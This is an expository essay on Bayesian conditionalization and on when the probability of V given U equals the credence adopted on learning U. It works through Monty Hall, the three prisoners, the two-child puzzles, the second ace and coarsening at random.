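# Conditioning on a proposition and learning that it is true

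## Two numbers: the probability of V given U, and the credence adopted on learning U

Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree. A person can be sure that she is alive, fairly confident of rain tomorrow and very doubtful that her lottery ticket will win, and Bayesians represent these strengths of belief as numbers from 0 to 1, called *credences*. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, describes one interpretation of these numbers, due to Bruno de Finetti, on which a person's credence in a proposition is the price she regards as fair for a bet that pays 1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. Bayesians also hold that a reasonable person's credences obey the laws of probability, so her credences in a full set of rival possibilities add up to 1.

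Two numbers are easy to confuse. One is the probability of a proposition V given another proposition U, which a person has now, whatever she later learns. The other is the credence in V that she should adopt if she learns that U is true. The standard Bayesian rule for learning equates them, which in most everyday cases is so natural that nobody notices. But puzzles in which the rule seems to give the wrong answer go back to the late nineteenth century, and Shafer (2021) observes in *Comment* that the many people who have explained them have never agreed on the explanation.

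A die makes a good first case. Someone rolls a fair die under a cup, having promised to look at it and announce whether the number is even or odd. Let V be the proposition that the die shows a six, and U the proposition that it shows an even number. Before the announcement an onlooker has credence 1/6 in each face, so her credence in V is 1/6 and her credence in U is 1/2. The *conditional probability* of V given U is a ratio of two such credences:

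P(V given U) = P(V and U) / P(U), for P(U) above 0.

A six is always even, so "V and U" is just V, and the ratio is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3.

Now the roller looks and says "even". The onlooker drops her credence in one, three and five to 0. She had equal credences in two, four and six, and the announcement favours none of them over the others, so each goes up to 1/3. Her new credence in a six is therefore the conditional probability of a six given "even", which she could have worked out before the cup moved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same steps, setting the credences in possibilities incompatible with U to 0, then multiplying the rest by a common factor (here 2) so that they again add up to 1. The general rule, *conditionalization*, is that when one learns U and nothing stronger, one's new credence in V should equal one's old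 P(V given U).

### A ratio and a rule

The first number can be worked out without learning U. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, Frank Ramsey explained the degree of belief in V given U through a bet on V that is called off if U is false. Suppose the onlooker pays x for a ticket that pays 1 if the die shows a six and returns her money if the number is odd. She thinks she has a 1/6 chance of collecting 1 and a 1/2 chance of getting x back, so the ticket is worth 1/6 + x/2 to her. The price is fair when that sum equals x, which makes x equal to 1/3. She can set this price and buy the ticket without ever seeing the die, because the price depends only on credences she already has. The same reasoning for any U and V gives the ratio above.

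Bayes' theorem, which people often mistake for the rule of learning, belongs on this side too. It rewrites the ratio as

P(V given U) = P(U given V) × P(V) / P(U),

or, for the die, 1 × 1/6 divided by 1/2. That is algebra on one person's credences at one moment. So is the inference that *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* offers as the natural way of drawing a conclusion from a conditional probability: if P(V given U) is r and P(U) is p, then P(V) is at least r times p. The conclusion concerns the credence in V that one should have already, while still unsure of U. For the die it gives at least 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6, which is exactly what the onlooker started with.

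Conditionalization relates credences at two different times, which no law of probability does. Suppose an onlooker hears that a die has landed even and sets her credence in a six to 1/2, with 1/4 each for two and four. Her credences add up to 1 both before and after the announcement, so she breaks no law of probability at either time. If she has made a mistake, it lies in how she changed her credences, and a further norm is needed to rule out that change. Philosophers call the laws of probability *synchronic* norms, which govern credences at a time, and conditionalization a *diachronic* norm, which governs how credences change over time.

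Ramsey explained belief in V given U by the conditional bet, and warned that it need not match the degree to which a person would believe V if she were certain of U, since coming to know U might, for psychological reasons, upset her whole system of beliefs. Some pages later in the same essay, he said that after observing a fact, his degree of belief in another proposition should "obviously" equal his earlier degree of belief in it given that fact. Rescorla quotes this passage in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization* as an early statement of the norm. The rule is consistent with the warning, because the warning is about what a person would in fact come to believe and the rule is about what she should believe. But Ramsey relies on "obviously" where an argument is needed, and much of the later literature tries to supply one.

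The ratio is undefined when P(U) is 0, but some propositions with probability 0 could still be true. A dart that lands at random along a line has probability 0 of hitting any exact point, though it must hit some point. Given that it landed on one of two marked points, it seems sensible to give each of them probability 1/2. Hájek argues from cases like this that "the probability of V given U" never meant the ratio. People had that concept long before anyone wrote the formula, which constrains the concept without defining it, and does so only when the two credences exist and P(U) is above 0. With a die or a pack of cards, the formula settles the number, so the dispute makes no difference.

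### How "updating" got its name

Shafer traces how the two numbers came to be treated as one. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Abraham de Moivre calculated the probability of two events both happening by multiplying the probability of the first by the probability of the second "when the first shall have been consider'd as having happen'd". The second factor was the probability of the next event in the new situation that a betting game had reached, and the ratio followed from the multiplication. In the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians found it more convenient to begin with a single probability measure over everything at once, and they made the ratio the definition of conditional probability.

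According to Shafer, it became natural only after the Second World War to think of conditional probability as something one *does* to a set of probabilities. The earliest instance he has found is a 1957 report on the psychology of learning by William Estes and Patrick Suppes, in which the experimenter may "conditionalize" probabilities. "Update", in this sense, seems to date only from the late 1970s. The idea that probabilities should follow knowledge is older. Ramsey had it in 1926, and Shafer finds the mathematician Felix Hausdorff changing a probability in 1901 on learning that some supposition is correct. The later idea was that one can perform an operation on a whole distribution, with any U as the input. When the same symbol stands for both the ratio and the result of this operation, it takes some effort to see that one can ask whether the two are equal.

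### Two conditions that make the numbers equal

The question has a precise answer. Write P for a person's credences before she learns something and Q for her credences afterwards, and suppose that both obey the laws of probability. Two conditions matter:

1. *Certainty*: Q(U) = 1.
2. *Rigidity*: Q(V given U) = P(V given U). Learning has left the probability of V conditional on U where it was.

If Q(U) is 1, the possibilities in which U is false have no credence left, so Q(V) is the same as Q(V and U). Dividing by Q(U), which is 1, changes nothing, so Q(V) = Q(V given U). By rigidity, that is P(V given U). Hence

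Q(V) = P(V given U).

The converse also holds. If Q(V) equals P(V given U) for every proposition V, then Q(U) equals P(U given U), which is 1, so certainty holds. Rigidity follows in one more line. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey states that the two conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient for this equality, and remarks that one can prove it on the back of an envelope. So whenever the credence someone adopts in V differs from her old P(V given U), either she is less than certain of U or her credence in V conditional on U has changed.

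The proof does not assume that U is true. If the roller misreads a five and says "even", an onlooker who trusts him completely still ends up with credence 1/3 in a six. Many statements of the rule speak of "learning" or "observing" a fact, so they seem to cover only true propositions. Rescorla thinks this is a defect, because scientists and statisticians routinely condition on instrument readings that may be wrong, and a norm for them should cover those cases too.

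Rescorla argues that this result is not much of a norm. Suppose the rule is that if you become certain of U, and your credences conditional on U stay the same, you should adopt P(V given U) as your credence in V. Nobody with coherent credences could break it. The onlooker who put 1/2 on a six complies, because her credence in a six given an even number went from 1/3 to 1/2, so the second condition doesn't hold for her. Jeffrey is content with this. He thinks coherence alone justifies conditionalization where both conditions hold, and nothing justifies it where they fail. But then his conditions alone give no ground for criticizing someone who changes her conditional credences on a whim. Rescorla wants such a ground, so he asks when a person *ought* to keep them fixed. His answer is causal: roughly, when her new credences in U and its negation are the only source of all her other changes in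 credence. The onlooker heard only "even", so she should not have changed her credence in a six relative to the two and the four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the same conclusion by appeal to evidence, arguing for rescaling by a common factor because U is true in all three possibilities and cannot by itself distinguish between them.

Rescorla seems right that the demand for rigidity is the substantive part of the rule. A drawback is that whether someone has broken the rule then depends on how her credences came to change, which we cannot always tell from her credences before and after.

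### What, exactly, was learned

Certainty is the easier condition to check, and it fails often. Jeffrey borrows an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A recording of Shakespeare is about to play, and the listener knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, with credence about 1/2 in each. She hears the voice and becomes 0.9 sure that it is Gielgud. Something definite in the sound changed her credence, but she can't put it into a sentence, so she has no proposition to condition on. Let V be the proposition that the reader loved the actress Vivien Leigh, and suppose she gives V credence 0.95 if the reader is Olivier and 0.05 if he is Gielgud. The sound of the voice is irrelevant to those two conditional credences, so rigidity holds for both. Her new credence in V is then the weighted average 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.14, whereas her old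 probability of V given Gielgud was 0.05. The two differ only because she is not certain that the reader is Gielgud. Philosophers now call the weighted average Jeffrey conditionalization, and it is the natural replacement for the rule.

Other gaps come from conditioning on the wrong proposition. Suppose the roller of the die had said, "It's even, and it's more than three." The onlooker is now certain that the number is even, and P(six given even) is still 1/3, but her credence in a six should be 1/2, because only four and six remain. Had he said, "It's even, and it's less than five," it should be 0. Her *total evidence* is the strongest proposition that she has learned. As Schurz formulates it in *The requirement of total evidence*, the requirement is that one should conditionalize one's degrees of belief on all of one's total evidence. Deductive logic has no counterpart to this requirement,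 because a valid argument from some of one's premises stays valid when one adds the others, whereas a further premise can raise or lower a probability.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who named the requirement in 1950, assigned it to the methodology of induction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*. The die example shows why this makes sense. The onlooker's old credences still give P(six given even) as 1/3 after the roller has also said "more than three". She needs guidance on which of her old conditional probabilities to adopt as her new credence, and no single ratio can provide that.

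Leaving out part of the evidence makes rigidity fail. When the onlooker learns that the number is even and more than three, her credence in a six given an even number rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but her credences conditional on everything she learned stay the same. This is presumably why Jeffrey calls rigidity "the ghost of the defunct condition of total evidence". Rigidity requires more than that condition, however, since it can fail for other reasons even when a person conditions on everything of which she has become certain.

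The onlooker learned both that the number was even and that the roller *said* so. In the first version of the game the second fact adds nothing, because the roller had promised to announce "even" or "odd" whatever came up, and so he says "even" exactly when the number is even. If he had been free to choose among several true remarks, his choice of this one might have carried information about the number. That freedom causes the difficulty in the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens one of three doors.

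## How the report was chosen: Monty Hall, the two children and the second ace

The Monty Hall problem is named after the host of an American television game show. Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, traces it to two short letters by the biostatistician Steve Selvin in a 1975 volume of *The American Statistician*. It became famous in September 1990, when Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's version in her *Parade* column. A contestant faces three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. She picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers her the chance to switch to door 2. Vos Savant told her to switch, because door 1 had a 1/3 chance of hiding the car and door 2 had a 2/3 chance. According to Skeptic's *Dice, Mr. Smith, and Monty*, *Parade* received over 10,000 letters in reply, many from highly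 educated readers who insisted that she was wrong.

Her critics could appeal to the formula for conditional probability. Let V be the proposition that the car is behind door 1, and U the proposition that it is not behind door 3. The contestant starts with credence 1/3 in each door, so her credence in "V and U" is 1/3 and her credence in U is 2/3. Dividing the first by the second gives P(V given U) = 1/2. She has learned that U is true, so it seems her new credence in V should be 1/2 and she has nothing to gain by switching.

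This leaves out the fact that the host might have opened door 2 instead. He never opens the door she picked and never reveals the car. If the car is behind door 2, he therefore has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he has a choice, and we need a number for what he does with it. Let q be the chance that he opens door 3 in that case. Four things can happen:

- The car is behind door 1 and he opens door 3 (probability q/3).
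- The car is behind door 1 and he opens door 2 (probability (1 − q)/3).
- The car is behind door 2 and he opens door 3 (probability 1/3).
- The car is behind door 3 and he opens door 2 (probability 1/3).

When the contestant sees door 3 open, only the first and third remain, so

P(V given that the host opened door 3) = (q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q/(1 + q).

If the host flips a coin when he has a choice, q is 1/2 and the answer is vos Savant's 1/3. If he opens door 3 whenever he can, q is 1 and the critics are right that the answer is 1/2. If he opens door 3 only when he must, q is 0 and opening it reveals that the car is behind door 2. The mathematician Leonard Gillman made the general point that the contestant cannot work out her odds without knowing the host's tactics, and *Monty Hall problem revisited once more* (2018) takes up his point.

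### Why the usual explanation is shaky

People often defend vos Savant's answer by saying that the contestant had a 1/3 chance of being right at the start and knew that the host would show her a goat whatever happened, so his doing it can't have changed that chance. Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, calls this the "Shaky Solution". Its conclusion is true if the host flips a coin when he has two doors to choose from, but the argument doesn't use that fact, and the conclusion is false if he always opens the lowest-numbered door he can. With door 1 taken, such a host opens door 3 only if the car is behind door 2. Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, list more than twenty published explanations of the puzzle, many by mathematicians and philosophers, that they think reach the right answer by a similarly bad shortcut.

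The one-line argument lets the contestant be sure beforehand that her credence in door 1 will be 1/3 on average, but not that it will be 1/3 whichever door the host opens. If he opens door 2 instead of door 3, the same calculation puts the probability that the car is behind door 1 at (1 − q)/(2 − q). He opens door 3 with probability (1 + q)/3 and door 2 with probability (2 − q)/3. Weighted by those probabilities, the two answers average q/3 + (1 − q)/3, which is 1/3 for every q. The host's coin supplies the missing step by making doors 2 and 3 interchangeable. The two answers must then be equal, and since they average 1/3, each is 1/3. Gill finds this the most elegant proof.

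Gill also thinks that the dispute over conditional probabilities is about the wrong question, because vos Savant's reader asked what to do, not how probable anything was. He credits a 1991 paper by Morgan and colleagues with the result that switching is never worse than staying, since q/(1 + q) is never more than 1/2. A contestant who only wants the car therefore doesn't need to know q, but we need it to work out what credence she should have in V.

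### Hosts with other habits

Fallis and Lewis point out that vos Savant's wording does not specify the initial chances of the three doors, or whether the host must open a door, reveal a goat and offer a switch. They think it is clear enough how a puzzle-solver should fill these gaps. But each way of filling them gives a different host, and a formula that covers them all is useful.

Rosenthal gives a rule that he calls the Proportionality Principle. If several alternatives are equally likely before an observation, their probabilities afterwards are proportional to the chance of that observation under each alternative. Let a be the chance that the host opens door 3 and shows a goat if the car is behind door 1, and b the chance that he does so if it is behind door 2. Then the probability that the car is behind door 1 is a/(a + b).

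| The host's habit | a | b | Probability of door 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows a goat, and flips a coin if he has a choice | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Always shows a goat, and prefers door 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Always shows a goat, and prefers door 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Opens door 2 or door 3 at random, and happens to show a goat | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Opens a door only if the contestant has picked the car | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

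The contestant sees the same thing, door 3 open with a goat behind it, in every row where that can happen. In all these rows U is true and P(V given U) is 1/2, but the right credence in V ranges from 0 to 1.

The host who opens a door at random surprises people most. When the car is behind door 2, he opens door 3 only half the time, and the other half he exposes the car. The ordinary host never exposes the car, so he always opens door 3 when the car is behind door 2. In Rosenthal's version, the host slips on a banana peel and falls against a door that happens to hide a goat. Pynes, in *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls*, objects that this case, as Rosenthal words it, is logically equivalent to the original, and he constructs another in which the chances really are even. Whether or not Pynes is right about the wording, if where the host falls is independent of where the car is, then a equals b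 and the answer is 1/2.

The 100-door version of Monty Hall, a popular aid to intuition, is misleading if the host opens doors at random. The contestant picks one door and the host opens 98 others, all with goats. If the host knows where the car is, she wins 99 times in 100 by switching. In the comments on *Josh Miller's alternative, more intuitive, formulation of Monty Hall problem*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, one reader said he would switch even if the host had found 98 goats by luck. Other readers correctly disagreed. The contestant picks the car with probability 1/100, and the host is then sure to find only goats. She picks a goat with probability 99/100, but a host who opens doors at random then leaves the car behind the one remaining door only once in 99 tries. The host therefore reveals 98 goats with probability 1/100 in each case, so she gains nothing by switching.

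Miller's version, which Gelman helped to rewrite, replaces the doors with tennis players. Two are evenly matched amateurs and the third is a professional who always beats them. Someone picks player A at random to bet on, and then B plays C and wins. B is certain to win if B is the professional, and has a 1/2 chance if A is, because B and C are then both amateurs. So B is the professional with probability 2/3. The win also proves that C is not the professional. Conditioning on that alone would give 1/2, as it does with the doors, but with tennis players it is hard to forget that B also won a match. Gelman had a reservation about Miller's first draft, which used boxers. He guessed that people choose B easily because they take a win to show that B is the better fighter, and so would put B's chance much nearer to 1 than to 2/3.

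The effect does not require anyone to decide what to reveal, and in the tennis puzzle nobody does. Rosenthal gives another case with the same numbers. A bag holds an all-red card, an all-black card and a mixed card with one face of each colour. A friend draws one at random and puts it on the table with a red side up. The chance that the hidden side is also red is 2/3, because the all-red card always lands with a red side up and the mixed card does so only half the time. Ruling out the black card and treating the other two as still equally likely gives the wrong answer, 1/2.

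### The three prisoners and the idea of a protocol

The three prisoners problem is older. Martin Gardner, who wrote the "Mathematical Games" column in *Scientific American*, described it as already "making the rounds" in October 1959. In Gardner (1959), *Probability and Ambiguity*, three condemned men, A, B and C, are in separate cells when the governor pardons one of them by drawing a name from a hat. The warden knows who it is but must keep it secret, so A asks him to name one of the *others* who will die. A proposes that the warden name C if B is pardoned and B if C is pardoned, and flip a coin to choose between them if A is pardoned. The warden objects that A would learn too much by seeing whether he flips a coin, so the warden goes away for the night and tells A in the morning that B will die. A is delighted, because he thinks the pardon must be either his or C's and his chance of living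 has risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

A's chance of a pardon has not risen to 1/2, because this is the Monty Hall problem with a pardon in place of the car. A's cell is the door the contestant picked, B's is the door the host opened and C's is the door she could switch to. Gardner lists four possibilities: the warden names B because C has the pardon (probability 1/3), names C because B has it (1/3), or, if A has it, tosses a coin and names B (1/6) or C (1/6). Once he has named B, only the first and third remain, so C is twice as likely as A to have the pardon, and A's chance is still 1/3. If the warden instead named B with probability q when A had the pardon, A's chance would be q/(1 + q), as with the doors. In Gardner's story A taps the news through a water pipe to C, who copies A's reasoning and is equally pleased to think his chance is 1/2, when it is 2/3.

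A could have noticed that something was wrong before he asked, because the same reasoning would have raised his estimate of his chances to 1/2 whichever prisoner the warden named. Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* gives a version in which one of three prisoners will die, and one of them asks the guard to name another who will go free. His chance of survival then seems to fall from 2/3 to 1/2 merely because he persuaded the guard to talk.

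A can have credence 1/3 in his own pardon even though its probability is 1/2 given that B will die, and 1/2 given that C will die, and at least one of the two must die. This is possible because the two propositions overlap. If A has the pardon, B and C both die, so that case counts towards both conditional probabilities. The warden's answers do not overlap, because he names only one man. A's credences after the two possible answers must therefore average to his current credence of 1/3, so they can't both be 1/2.

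Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, describe the mistake as conditioning in the wrong space. The *naive space* for this puzzle contains three possible worlds, one for each man who might have the pardon. The *sophisticated space* contains four pairs, each made up of a world and what A hears in it, and these are the four possibilities on Gardner's list. Conditioning on the proposition that B will die, in the naive space, gives 1/2, while conditioning on the proposition that the warden *names* B, in the sophisticated space, gives 1/3.

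Assigning probabilities to the sophisticated space requires a *protocol*, a rule, possibly random, for what the learner is told or shown in each possible situation. A's instructions to the warden are a protocol, and so is the habit of each host in the table. Shafer calls a rule of this kind a "protocol for new information" and uses the prisoners to show why probability needs one. He argues that the prisoner should condition on the guard's saying that Carl will go free, not just on Carl's going free. He notes that even this is a simplification, because it assumes the prisoner was sure to get an answer. If the guard would have kept quiet unless the prisoner was safe, any answer would show that the prisoner was safe.

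Grünwald and Halpern give a case in which the jailer's report is very informative. Suppose that the jailer would never name C if he could avoid it, and he names C. If A were going to live, the jailer could have named B, and would have. So A now knows that B will live, which he could not have inferred from C's fate alone.

### Two children, at least one of them a boy

In May 1959, a few months before the prisoners problem, Gardner asked his readers about a Mr. Smith who has two children, at least one of them a boy. What is the probability that both are boys? In order of birth, the four combinations boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy and girl-girl are equally likely, if we ignore the slight excess of boys among births. The information rules out only girl-girl, so Gardner's answer was 1/3.

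Gardner changed his mind in the October column. He wrote that many readers had correctly pointed out that the answer depends on how one got the information. If someone picks a family at random from all two-child families with at least one boy, the answer is 1/3. Suppose instead that someone picks from all two-child families, and an informant then says either "at least one is a boy" or "at least one is a girl", choosing at random if the family has one of each. Gardner explains that the answer is then 1/2, because the informant says something in all four cases, and in two of them the children are of the same sex. Khovanova (2011), in *Martin Gardner's Mistake*, regrets that his first solution is still better known than the correction.

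One number separates the two procedures. Suppose that a parent of two boys always says "at least one is a boy", and that a parent of a boy and a girl says it with chance r. Two-boy families make up 1/4 of the total and mixed families 1/2. The probability of two boys, given that the parent says it, is therefore

(1/4) / (1/4 + r/2) = 1/(1 + 2r).

If a parent truthfully answers yes to "Do you have a boy?", r = 1 and the chance that both children are boys is 1/3. If the parent picks a child at random and mentions that he is a boy, r = 1/2 and the chance is 1/2. In *Variations on the two-child problem*, Börgers and Nour Eddine (2023) describe a school principal who sends all families with boys to room 333 to hear about athletics. Mr. Smith gets up, which in effect answers yes, so the chance that his other child is a boy is 1/3. They contrast this with meeting Mr. Smith in the street by accident,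 when he is walking with a young boy and introduces him as his son. Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982) discussed that version in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*. Its answer is 1/2 if he is equally likely to walk with either child. If he never took a daughter out, r would be 1 and the answer 1/3.

Khovanova gives examples in which the probability of two boys is 1 or 0, depending on how Mr. Smith chooses what to say. If he prefers to talk about daughters, he mentions a boy only when he has no girls, so r is 0 and both children must be boys. If he likes to boast about his sons, he would have said "I have two boys" had it been true, so his saying "at least one" means he has only one. She leaves it to the reader to invent a procedure for any probability in between.

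People can know the distinction and still make mistakes with it. In its solution to the puzzle, Scientific American's *Melt Your Mind with These Probabilities* describes a bet on two coins. Someone flips them and tells you that at least one came up heads, "picking this coin at random". If you bet that the other is tails, you supposedly win two times out of three. That is true if the person tells you whenever there is at least one head. If he picks a coin at random and announces whichever face it shows, you win only half the time.

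### Tuesday's boy and a boy named Adam

In 2010 Gary Foshee revived the puzzle in a very short talk at the Gathering for Gardner, a meeting of Gardner's admirers. He said he had two children, one of whom was a boy born on a Tuesday, and asked for the probability that he had two boys. The weekday affects the calculation, though it looks irrelevant. Sex and weekday together make 14 equally likely kinds of child, and so 196 equally likely kinds of two-child family. Of these, 27 include a boy born on a Tuesday. The other child is a girl in 14 of them and a boy in 13, so the probability of two boys is 13/27, which is much closer to 1/2 than to 1/3.

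Börgers and Nour Eddine explain why such a detail matters, using a boy named Adam. A family with two boys has two chances of having an Adam, much as someone with two raffle tickets has two chances of a prize. Let p be the chance that a boy has the feature in question. The feature turns up in a fraction 2p − p² of two-boy families and a fraction p of mixed families, which are twice as common. The probability of two boys, given a boy with the feature, is then

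(2p − p²) / (2p − p² + 2p) = (2 − p)/(4 − p).

At p = 1/7, the chance of a Tuesday birth, the probability that both children are boys is 13/27. At p = 1/50, which they use for the name Adam, it is 0.4975, and they got almost exactly that in a simulation of a billion families. At p = 1 every boy has the feature, so the probability is the familiar 1/3.

This seems to prove too much, because the answer is 13/27 whichever day the boy was born. Every boy was born on some day, so anyone with at least one boy should have a 13/27 chance of having two. Khovanova makes this point against an imaginary opponent by having the father mumble the day. She also notes that in a week of d days the chance would be (2d − 1)/(4d − 1), so changing the calendar would change a man's chance of having another son. The problem, as with the prisoners, is that the cases overlap. A family with one boy born on a Tuesday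 and another on a Friday counts towards both days. Börgers and Nour Eddine illustrate this with a dart that lands at random on a square. Its chance of hitting the top right quarter is 1/4, but two overlapping regions can cover the whole square so that the chance is 1/3 given either region.

A father who mentions a single weekday can mention only one of his sons' birthdays, and what his remark is worth depends on how he came to make it. Khovanova works through several procedures:

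- A father flips a coin to choose one of his children and reports its sex and weekday of birth. If he reports a Tuesday boy, the probability of two boys is 1/2.
- A researcher finds a father with at least one son and asks for the weekday of a son, chosen at random if there are two. If the answer is Tuesday, the probability is 1/3.
- A researcher sends fathers home until one turns up who has a son born on a Tuesday. For him the probability is 13/27.

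The probability of two sons is also 13/27 if we ask a father of two, "Yes or no, do you have a son born on a Tuesday?" and he says yes. If a friend instead volunteers that he has a son born on a Tuesday, Khovanova thinks the problem has no definite answer until we know why he mentioned the son and the Tuesday. Strictly she is right, though 13/27 looks like the least likely answer, because it requires someone with a prior interest in boys and in Tuesdays, which few fathers have.

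In a last variation from Börgers and Nour Eddine, the answer depends on how a fact came to light as well as on the fact itself. The government orders every family with a boy to send one, of the family's choosing, to register for the draft, and Mr. Smith arrives with a boy who gives his name as Adam. If families with two boys choose by a coin toss, the chance that Mr. Smith has two boys is close to 1/3 if the name is rare, and lower if it is common. A family with two boys sends only one of them, so it is about as likely as a mixed family to send an Adam, and mixed families are twice as common. The chance would be about 1/2 if one had learned only that Mr. Smith has a son named Adam.

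### The second ace

John Freund published the puzzle of the second ace in 1965. A friend is dealt two cards at random from four, the ace and deuce of spades and the ace and deuce of hearts. There are six equally likely hands. Five contain at least one ace and only one contains both, so given that she has an ace, the probability that she has two is 1/5. Three hands contain the ace of spades and one of those also contains the ace of hearts, so given that she has the ace of spades, the probability of two aces is 1/3. By symmetry it is also 1/3 given the ace of hearts. Suppose she admits to having an ace and then accidentally reveals its suit. Either way, the probability seems to jump from 1/5 to 1/3, although we already knew that her ace must have some suit.

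Whether our credence that she has two aces should rise depends on how we learn the suit. Under one protocol, we ask whether she has an ace, she says yes, and we then ask whether she has the ace of spades. She says yes to this with probability 3/5, and our credence should then rise to 1/3. If she says no, her only ace is the heart, and our credence should fall to 0. The average of these two credences, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 3/5 × 1/3 + 2/5 × 0 = 1/5, which was our credence before the second question.

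Under another protocol, she chooses which suit to tell us. With one ace she names its suit, and with both she names spades with chance q. Of the three hands that contain the ace of spades, the two with a single ace always lead her to say "spades", and the pair of aces does so with chance q. After she says "spades", the probability of two aces is

q/(q + 2).

If she flips a coin, the probability that she has a second ace is 1/5, and we have learned nothing about it from the suit. The probability reaches 1/3 only if she always says "spades" when she can, and in that case we would know from "hearts" that she has just one ace. No rule for choosing which suit to name would give 1/3 for both suits.

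The second protocol can be made to look like the first. After the friend has said that she has an ace, we ask her to pick one of her aces at random, and then ask whether it is the ace of spades. She says yes. We now know that she has the ace of spades, which seems the same as what we would learn by asking directly. But if she had both aces, she would have said yes only half the time. A commenter on *Drawing Two Aces*, a LessWrong post, calculates that a yes has probability 1 for each of the two hands in which the ace of spades is the only ace, and 1/2 for the hand with both aces, so the probability that she has both aces stays at 1/5.

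The effect is just as strong with a full pack. Futility Closet's *The Paradox of the Second Ace* (2012) gives the figures for a bridge hand of 13 cards. If a player says yes to "Do you have at least one ace?", the probability that she has more than one is just under 37 percent. If she says yes to "Do you have the ace of spades?", it is just over 56 percent. If she says yes to the first question and then names the suit of one of her aces, chosen at random, the probability stays just under 37 percent, because her choice favours no suit.

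### Learning U, and learning that U was the report

Bar-Hillel and Falk conclude that a probability space for a problem like these should represent both the reported outcome and the "statistical experiment which yielded it". Grünwald and Halpern, who put the point in terms of the naive and sophisticated spaces, credit it to a 1985 paper by Shafer and a 1993 paper by Halpern and Mark Tuttle. The learner finds out that U is true and that U is what she was told or shown, when she might have been told or shown something else. The fact that she got this report is further evidence about the world whenever some of the states in which U is true were more likely than others to produce it.

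None of this is a counterexample to conditionalization, because the contestant has learned something stronger than U, that the host opened door 3. Fallis and Lewis therefore say that the intuitive answer, that the two remaining doors are equally likely, violates Carnap's requirement of total evidence. Jeffrey's two conditions lead to the same diagnosis. With a host who flips a coin, the contestant becomes certain that there is no car behind door 3, so the first condition holds. But her credence in door 1, conditional on there being no car behind door 3, falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when he opens it, so rigidity fails.

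Conditioning on the stronger proposition is harder for the contestant. Her credences about where the car is contain P(V given U), but not the probability that this host would open door 3 if the car were behind door 1. That probability has to come from her beliefs about the host, and she may have no firm ones. Such a probability isn't always needed. A truthful friend who is asked "Do you have the ace of spades?" says yes with every hand that contains the card. As with the roller of the die, the friend's answer adds nothing to the fact it reports, so the naive calculation is right.

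## When being told U comes to the same as conditioning on U

The friend's answer about the ace of spades gives us no information beyond the fact it reports, but when the host opens a door we learn more than what is behind it. It would help to tell such cases apart in advance, because the naive space is much easier to work with. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, each of 100 people may or may not have a disease. The naive space already has 2¹⁰⁰ states, and the sophisticated space can be far larger.

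Let the naive space W be a finite set of states of the world, exactly one of which is actual. We treat a report as a set of states. When the warden tells A that B will die, for example, his report is the set containing the two states in which A or C has the pardon. Let O be the set of reports that the learner might hear. Grünwald and Halpern assume that she hears exactly one of them and that it is true. The sophisticated space is then the set of all pairs (w, U) such that U is in O and w is in U. P gives her credence in each pair. Her credence in a state w is the sum of P over the pairs that contain w, and her credence that she will hear U is the sum of P over the pairs that contain U.

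She can condition on U itself or on the stronger proposition that she hears U. The computer scientist Jaeger (2011), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, distinguishes them as "U has occurred" and "U is observed". We want to know when

P(V given that she hears U) = P(V given U)

for every proposition V about the state of the world.

### Equal chances wherever U is true

Statisticians had met the question in another form. Heitjan and Rubin, in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, a paper from 1991, dealt with data that are "coarse", meaning that the record gives only a set containing the true value. A rounded number is coarse, and so is a missing one, for which the set contains every possible value. They looked for conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that made the data coarse, and named the main one *coarsening at random*, or CAR. Grünwald and Halpern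 credit the theorem that answers the question above to Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997), in *Coarsening at random*. Call a state *live* if it has positive probability, and take a report U that the learner has some chance of hearing. The following are equivalent:

1. For every state w in U, P(w given that she hears U) = P(w given U).
2. Given that U is true, whether she hears U is independent of which state in U is actual.
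3. In every live state in U, the chance that she hears U equals P(she hears U given U).
4. The chance that she hears U is the same in every live state in U.

The fourth is the CAR condition, and its equivalence with the first follows from Bayes' theorem. For a live state w in U,

P(w given that she hears U) = P(she hears U given w) × P(w) / P(she hears U).

Conditioning on U itself gives P(w given U) = P(w) / P(U). Dividing one by the other,

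P(w given that she hears U) / P(w given U) = P(she hears U given w) × P(U) / P(she hears U).

Suppose she has the same chance c of hearing U in every live state in U. She never hears U when it is false, so P(she hears U) = c × P(U), and the right-hand side is c/c, or 1. The two probabilities of w therefore agree. Conversely, if they agree for every live w in U, the right-hand side is always 1, so the chance of hearing U is P(she hears U) / P(U) in every such state. If the two probabilities agree for each state, they also agree for any proposition V, because the probability of V is the sum of the probabilities of its states.

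When the chance of hearing U differs between states, the naive answer can be corrected by multiplying each state's naive probability by the chance of hearing U in that state, then rescaling. Rosenthal's Proportionality Principle is this rule for states that start out equally likely. In Monty Hall, a coin-flipping host opens door 3 with probability 1/2 if the car is behind door 1 and 1 if it is behind door 2, so CAR fails, and the corrected probability for door 1 is 1/3.

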